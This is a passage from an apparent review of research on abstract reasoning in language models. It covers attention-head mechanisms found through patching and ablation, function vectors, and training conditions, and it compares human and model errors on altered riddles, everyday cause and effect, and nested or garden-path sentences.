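$$s = \big[\ell^*(\text{ixe}) - \ell^*(\text{ks})\big] - \big[\ell(\text{ixe}) - \ell(\text{ks})\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit before the patch and $\ell^*$ its logit afterwards. A small set of early heads had scores clearly above zero. The same swap at the end of the prompt picked out the middle heads. For the retrieval heads, the two prompts had the same form but listed the last two tokens in opposite orders, so that only the token to fetch differed. A positive score means that a head pushed the model towards "ixe", not that the model went on to give that answer.

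As a second check, the researchers trained a probe to tell A-B-A from A-B-B using the heads' output, then tested it on prompts made of entirely different tokens. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent for the abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent for the symbolic induction heads.

Ablation showed that Llama-3.1-70B needs all three groups of attention heads. When the researchers switched off heads in order of their score for any one group, starting with the highest, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they chose random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same drop. These ablations used 40 prompts and measured only this task, so they don't show what else the heads do.

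### Other models and weak signals

All nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were almost perfect at the task after ten examples, and all had the three groups in the same order. Four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no clear evidence of abstraction heads.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how smaller models respond to prompts with only one example. One example is enough to identify the pattern, but Gemma-2-2B completed only 17 per cent of A-B-A patterns correctly, compared with 99 per cent after ten examples. Mostly the same heads mattered in both cases, but some had up to eight times as much effect with ten examples. Wessel then copied the activity of these heads from runs with ten examples into runs with one.

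| Accuracy on A-B-A patterns after one example (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 17 | 60 | 27 |
| Random heads | 9 | 67 | 30 |
| Abstraction heads | 20 | 82 | 57 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 71 | 83 | 83 |
| Same, from a run with different tokens | 54 | 83 | 56 |
| All three groups | 88 | 95 | 96 |

The last row is the least informative, although its result looks the most impressive. Both runs ended with the same unfinished pattern, so the retrieval heads may have just carried the answer across. The row above avoids this problem because a run with different tokens has a different answer. With different tokens, the patch worked just as well in Llama, but produced about two-thirds of the gain in Gemma and half in Qwen.

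This is some of the clearest support for the representation explanation. After one example, the late layers could often apply the right pattern but received too weak a signal about which pattern it was. The weak point varied by model, since strengthening the abstraction heads alone helped Llama and Qwen a great deal but hardly helped Gemma. Because the patch supplies information about which pattern to apply, it shows that the late layers can apply the pattern, not that the model could have worked it out from one example.

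Wessel also tested the later stages by giving the model prompts with no examples and adding a function vector, a summary of a task made by averaging each selected head's output over many prompts and summing the averages. In Gemma, the A-B-A vector raised the share of completions that followed A-B-A from 1 to 86 per cent. Switching off nine retrieval heads cut this to 13 per cent, while switching off seven symbolic induction heads cut it only to 65. The vector can therefore largely replace the middle stage, but the model still needs the late one. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get this effect. At its original size, it raised the share only to 2 per cent, so the experiment may have pushed the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

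### Training conditions that produce these heads

Li and Webb mainly studied this kind of pattern. They trained small networks from scratch on prompts with one complete example and one unfinished one. Their main model had the same design as the smallest GPT-2 and developed three abstraction heads in its first layer. The original GPT-2 therefore probably lacks such heads because of its training rather than its design.

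The model seems to apply the pattern by rotating its activity at the last position, and it did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The early layers keep the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces (sets of directions in the activity), one for role A and one for role B. The last layers read the answer from only one of these subspaces. If the pattern is A-B-B, the right token may already be there, but if it is A-B-A, the middle layers rotate the activity to move the other token into that subspace.

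Li and Webb trained probes on one pattern and tested them on the other. The probes tracked a token's role in the first five layers and whether it was the answer in the last five. This fits a rotation, but the evidence comes only from probes and plots of the activity. The evidence for the abstraction heads is stronger because it includes patching.

To measure how far a model relied on roles, the researchers changed its activity $z$ at the third item of an A-B-A example:

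$$z \leftarrow z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B.$$

Here $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$ are the average activity at that position in A-B-A and A-B-B prompts. A-B-B prompts received the opposite change. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer the other pattern requires.

| What the researchers varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate (%) | More diverse training | Flip rate (%) |
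|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5 | 500 tokens | near 100 |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Tokens that only ever fill one role | All | near 0 | None | 98 |

With 200 training prompts, the models failed even on ordinary new prompts. The last row of the table shows that when every token appeared in only one role during training, the models still did almost perfectly on new prompts that kept those roles. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always been A became B. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed because they had learned a shortcut that the ordinary test could not detect. Models with a much larger vocabulary succeeded.

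A more general method can replace a shortcut of this kind as training continues. With a small vocabulary, the main model became accurate first, and its flip rate rose only after much more training, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment on variables. A far smaller two-layer network skipped the first stage. Its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it became accurate on a vocabulary of 50 tokens, compared with zero for the main model at the same point.

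Design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help with abstract roles, and the flip rate stayed at 90 per cent or higher. A network with no attention reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to become accurate. That network has no attention heads, so a flip shows only that a network encodes the pattern in a form that doesn't depend on particular tokens. Li and Webb say it is unknown how a network without attention does this. Their tests changed the tokens but not the patterns, so they don't show whether a trained model could pick up a new pattern such as A-A-B.

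### How far the heads ignore content and format

The output of the heads in large models still depends somewhat on content. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' output across prompts and measured how closely the similarities matched those expected from roles alone or tokens alone. The correlation was 0.56 with roles and 0.24 with tokens for the abstraction heads, and 0.69 and 0.03 for the symbolic induction heads. In the first version of the paper, they describe the mechanism as an approximation of symbol processing and suggest that the remaining token information might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others.

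A bigger problem is that function vectors can change with the format of the question. The heads that produce them are largely the same as the symbolic induction heads (a correlation of 0.86). Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, built function vectors for seven relations between words, such as "opposite of", from open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions and multiple-choice questions were almost at right angles.

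They then took vectors for "opposite of" from different kinds of question and added each to an English prompt ending in "salty". The vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. These vectors evidently contain the form of the expected answer as well as the relation.

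Other heads did represent the relation in much the same way across formats. Vectors made from those heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format the vectors came from. But in all four models, the top five of these heads included none of the five with the most influence on the model's answers. A model can therefore have an abstract representation of a relation and still produce its answers mostly through heads that mix the relation with the format.

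This finding bears only indirectly on the heads for repetition patterns, because the correlation of 0.86 comes from those patterns, not from relations between words. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of task use different heads. They found the same three stages in word analogies and in puzzles with strings of letters, but a head's score as an abstraction head in one task correlated only weakly with its score in another (0.08 to 0.20). Even within word analogies, the symbolic induction heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for opposites, with a correlation of −0.63.

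### From repetition patterns to word problems

The heads are good evidence against the idea that language models can only reuse familiar combinations of words, since "ks" and "ixe" are not a familiar combination. They are much weaker evidence about word problems. In Yang and colleagues' repetition task, role A always belonged to the first item of an example, so the role can't be separated from the position. Wessel describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copying step.

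The stamp problem has no such layout. Nadia is "she" in the second sentence, so a head that matches tokens would not find her there. The model also has to choose the right operations and calculate with the numbers it retrieves. One of the letter puzzles is closer to this, because the model has to turn "i j k" into "i j l", and "l" isn't in the original string. In that puzzle, MLP layers after the retrieval heads seem to supply the next letter. This division between choosing an operation and applying it resembles the one in the four-stage account of word problems, but nobody has shown that the same heads are involved.

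Even if they were, a model could still fail on an altered problem. The signal about the right rule may be too weak, as it was after one example in Wessel's experiments. Yang and colleagues found a similar sign in Llama-3.1-70B, whose symbolic induction heads produced output that matched the expected roles less closely when the model was wrong (0.49) than when it was right (0.63). The retrieval heads may fetch the wrong item because the model has lost a binding. Or every stage may work correctly but with a bad rule, such as one that subtracts the five small kiwis.

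A correct representation may also fail to affect the answer. In their earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) point out that the heads that represent a relation consistently work independently of the final output. They also found no representation of "previous" and "next" that stayed the same across formats, and link this to models' trouble generalising in such tasks.

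### Grouping by solution approach

If models represent problems abstractly, problems that need the same method should look alike inside the model even when their subjects differ. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., 2026) tested this on full written solutions. Eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solved 3,800 problems from five sources, ranging from grade-school word problems to competition questions. The researchers then ran each solution through the model again and recorded how active each component was and how much it mattered to the model's predictions. A program grouped the solutions by these measurements, without any information about their topics. Grouping them separately for each model and source gave 225 groups.

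Of the groups, 37 per cent consisted mainly of one topic, compared with 82 per cent when the program grouped the same solutions by their words. For competition problems, 1 group in 86 consisted mainly of one topic. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read five typical solutions from each group and found a specific shared method, such as checking a finite list of cases, in 82 and 77 per cent of the groups. They found one in 6 and 11 per cent of sets of five solutions drawn at random from other groups.

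That control is easy to beat, because solutions drawn from several groups are bound to vary more than those at the centre of one. Giving the judges groups based on wording would be more informative. Goudarzi and colleagues also report that all their groupings were more compact than random ones, but the program chooses groups to be compact, so its groups would probably pass this test even on meaningless data.

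In the most useful experiment, the researchers asked the models to solve 50 problems by different methods, and also reworded each problem twice. When the methods differed, the solutions fell into at least two groups for 60 to 96 per cent of problems, depending on the model. When the problems were reworded, 70 to 84 per cent of the new versions stayed in the original group in seven of the eight models, but only 48 per cent did in Mistral-7B.

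The percentages for method count problems, while those for rewording count reworded versions, so the contrast may look larger than it is. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, asking for different methods changed the group for 64 per cent of problems, and 28 of the 100 reworded versions changed group. Each problem had two reworded versions, so those 28 came from between 14 and 28 of the 50 problems, or 28 to 56 per cent. The gap could therefore be as small as 8 percentage points. In Ministral-8B, by the same calculation, asking for different methods changed the group for 94 per cent of problems and rewording did so for at most 36 per cent, which is a clear difference.

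Using ordinary mathematics problems and several families of models, the study adds evidence that internal activity depends on more than a problem's subject and wording. But its measurements average the activity of whole components over a whole solution, so they can't show whether two problems use the same rule. A different method also produces a different kind of text, with more equations or longer lists, and that alone could change the averages. Grouping by method also doesn't support abstract rules over shortcuts, since a shortcut is a method too. Goudarzi and colleagues say the next step is to find the components behind a particular group and test whether disabling them mainly harms performance on problems that need that method.

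In a follow-up paper, *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues trained models on worked solutions that shared either a method or a topic with the test problems. In one experiment, they paired each of two topics, probability and combinatorics, with each of two methods, double counting and reasoning about quantities that stay constant. Solutions with the same method helped more than solutions on the same topic. A model that had learned only separate habits for each topic should not benefit this way, but solutions that use the same method may also share phrases and layout that a model can copy.

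## The same weaknesses in people

Irrelevant details change people's answers as well as language models' answers. When this happens in a model, researchers often infer that the model doesn't reason abstractly. By the same inference, people don't reason abstractly either, unless a reasoner can have an abstract rule and still be swayed by details.

People can know a rule and still misapply it. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an earlier finding that people who can explain how to tell even numbers from odd ones often mistake a number like 798 for odd. Logic problems show a similar effect. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but its true conclusion makes it tempting to accept. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that people and models both judged such arguments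 more accurately when logic agreed with what they knew about the world. On simpler inferences, both did well and the content mattered little. An answer that depends on content is therefore weak evidence that a reasoner lacks the rule.

### Altered riddles

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", which removed the trick. They made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 adults, who each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

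| | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word (%) | Genuine riddles correct (%) | Altered riddles correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Average of nine models | 25 | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | not tested | 50.5 | 80.5 |

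Looking for a trick accounted for 91 per cent of the models' errors on altered riddles. People's most common error on genuine riddles was taking the question literally, which accounted for 58 per cent of their errors. These percentages exaggerate the contrast a little, because the altered riddles have no trick and looking for one is the obvious way to get them wrong. It is fairer to compare both groups on the altered riddles, where models looked for a trick 50 per cent of the time and people did so 12 per cent of the time.

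To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence for a shortcut tied to a familiar pattern. But recall doesn't always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and rarely fell for the altered ones. The researchers report that no model used extended reasoning, but they left Gemini at its default settings, so it may have reasoned without showing it. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also at its defaults, solved only 47 per cent of the altered riddles.

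Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 famous puzzles that kept the familiar wording but made the solutions trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With these numbers, they can never all become the same colour. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the chameleons in this version can all become the same colour, but it adapted the proof from the hard puzzle instead of using the simple pairing. All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6 to 74.2 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4 to 17.5.

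The researchers then moved 64 of the easy problems to new settings, such as football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model they tested did better, and GPT-4o's score rose from 33 to 52 per cent. The models could solve some of these problems once the wording no longer resembled a famous puzzle. The new versions may also have been clearer, since two of the models wrote the first drafts.

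The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Fascendini and colleagues excluded the eight trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so participants mostly had no remembered solution to misapply. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle might also answer "the horse is called Sunday" without noticing the change. People saw genuine and altered riddles side by side, which could have alerted them that some had no trick, whereas the models saw one question at a time. A few of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, the only accepted answer to the altered question "When is the end of Christmas?" is 25 December, but many people count Christmas as a season that runs into January.

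### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan found much closer agreement between people and models when they asked about ordinary events. One typical item is "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___", with a choice of "warmer" or "colder". They wrote 433 items about spills, pushes, directions and similar matters, and gave them to 142 people and 46 models. Some items ask for the outcome and others for the cause.

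People chose the intended answer 71 per cent of the time. They did better when asked whether a distant city was still north of Ali after he turned around (64 per cent) than when asked the same about a nearby object such as a painting (58 per cent), though turning around doesn't change whether either is north of him. Gemma-4-12B scored 61 per cent and tended to do better where people did better, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and question format. Models' and people's results on single items were still linked after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were and how probable they were according to an older model, GPT-2. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored much higher than people, at 90 and 87 per cent, and their errors resembled people's less.

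In a follow-up, the researchers changed only the object. They found that 79 per cent of people said coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same of stew. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so nearly everyone must have interpreted the stew question in the same unintended way. They may have assumed that the stove was mentioned for a reason and that Ali was about to heat the stew. That is a sensible interpretation of an odd story, as are models' interpretations of some irrelevant sentences in maths problems. It counts as a failure to reason abstractly only if the intended answer is clearly right.

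A second group of 70 people saw some questions twice, and those who got a question wrong the first time had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong again. This makes careless guessing an unlikely explanation. But the paper describes repeating only the questions that participants got wrong, so it is unclear what these odds were compared with.

To examine the mechanism, Studdiford and Lupyan patched attention heads one at a time. For each question they wrote three versions with different content but the same answer (a mountain in place of the painting) and three with a different relation and a different answer ("south of" in place of "north of"). They measured

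$$\Delta = \mathrm{LD}(p) - \mathrm{LD}(p \mid h \leftarrow h'),$$

where $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, $p$ is the original question, and $h'$ is the head's activity on the altered version. "Content-sensitive" heads had a larger effect when the content changed, and "abstraction-sensitive" heads when the relation changed.

The activity of content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better than the activity of abstraction-sensitive heads did. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the match between the model's answers and people's more than switching off random heads did, while switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less. These results held on average across 15 models. The researchers conclude that models resemble people because both match patterns, even though the models also contain abstract representations.

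The experiment supports a narrower claim. People's accuracy varied with content, so heads chosen because content changes their effect on the answer were the most likely to track that accuracy. The content-sensitive heads also tended to be in earlier layers, where damage affects everything that follows, while the random heads came from anywhere in the rest of the model. Removing the content-sensitive heads lowered the model's accuracy more than removing random heads did, so some of the lost resemblance to people may have been general damage. Nobody measured a mechanism in people, so the title's "shared mechanisms" is an inference from similar answers.

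### Nested sentences

The right answer is less open to dispute in a test of grammar. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", one clause sits inside another, and a reader could work out who chased whom from the grammar or from knowing that dogs chase cats. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, compared such sentences with implausible ones of the same form, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". They wrote 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses and asked 9,720 questions about them. They tested three models, each with and without extended reasoning.

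The table shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the simplest questions, which asked what someone did or who did something to whom.

| Nested clauses | Plausible (% correct) | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| 3 | 84 | 67 | 98 | 93 |
| 6 | 81 | 43 | 95 | 92 |

Without extended reasoning, Claude seems to have relied more on plausible meaning as the grammar got harder, but plausibility made almost no difference to its scores on the harder questions. At six clauses, it scored 38 points higher on plausible sentences than on implausible ones for the simple questions, 2 points lower for the medium ones and 2 points higher for the hard ones. The paper's headline figure for Claude is a median gap of 26.8 points, which is difficult to reconcile with the average gap of about 8 points in the paper's own scores. On questions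 about the consequences of someone's involvement, the models did better on implausible sentences than on plausible ones (20 per cent against 15), apparently because familiar associations led them to the wrong event.

The implausible sentences also contain rare verbs and awkward phrases, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", which could make them harder for any reader. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that common word pairings are part of what makes a sentence plausible. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to show that models use such cues, but it makes the specific cue harder to identify.

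Their human comparison is too small to support a conclusion. Twenty-four volunteers each read one of eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each of four depths. Three people answered six questions about each sentence, so every human score rests on 18 answers about a single sentence. Plausibility seemed to help at two depths and hurt at another. The researchers contrast this mixed result with the models' steady pattern, but one unusually easy sentence could have produced the human result.

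Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, collected far more human data, with 5,380 answers to questions about seven kinds of sentence. On sentences with two nested clauses, people answered 32 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 98 per cent. The conditions were harder for people, who saw each word for 0.4 seconds, could not reread and had five seconds to answer, while models have the whole sentence available throughout.

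### Whether similar errors have the same cause

People and models can get similar scores for different reasons. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that people fail on nested sentences because of limited working memory, which would explain why the strongest models barely struggle with them. People and models both did badly on "garden path" sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Asked whether the man hunted the deer, 13 per cent of people gave the intended answer, no. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort gave the intended answer to 32 per cent of such questions. But people scored only 19 per cent when the sentence was "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no misleading grammar, probably because most of them thought it likely that he was hunting the deer.

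Models also learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce people's assumptions about stew and stoves without processing the story as people do. The correlations that Studdiford and Lupyan found are compatible with both this explanation and a shared way of reasoning.

A different cause wouldn't by itself make the models' reasoning worse. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that a method should count as competent if it is general and flexible, whether or not people use it. They also criticize researchers for often treating a model's failure as proof that it lacks the ability, when psychologists accept that a nervous student may fail a test despite knowing the material. A model that has the ability can still fail because the task also requires something unrelated, because the model has too little computation available, or because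 another mechanism interferes, as when a shortcut competes with a sound rule.

One of Millière and Rathkopf's examples is a dispute over letter puzzles. GPT models solved many puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and that the models were bad at this without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf note that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the list.

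Unequal test conditions can reverse a result. Earlier researchers had found that people handled nested sentences more reliably than models. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) noted that the people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. When given a short prompt with a few examples, large models did as well as people or better. The riddle experiment may have a similar imbalance, since only the models had a remembered answer to overcome.

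### Warnings and extra time

People can often correct themselves when someone warns them or they have time to think. Studdiford and Lupyan accept this and say that someone who puts the painting on the wrong side of Ali can step back and see the mistake, but they didn't test it. Their participants read at their own pace, and some who repeated an error wrote a justification for it, but nobody had told them they were wrong. The people who answered the riddles had no time limit and still missed half of the genuine ones. None of these experiments compared people's answers before and after a warning.

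Extra time helps strong models too. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5's average on the four kinds of garden-path sentence rose from 47 to 88 per cent. On simple questions, extended reasoning nearly closed the gap between Claude's scores on plausible and implausible sentences. But Amouyal and colleagues found that extended reasoning made some small models worse, including the smallest Qwen model, which lost 26 points on average. So the ability to improve on a first answer doesn't distinguish people from models in general.

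Longer reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar version of a problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits would never change. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and applied the usual growth pattern.
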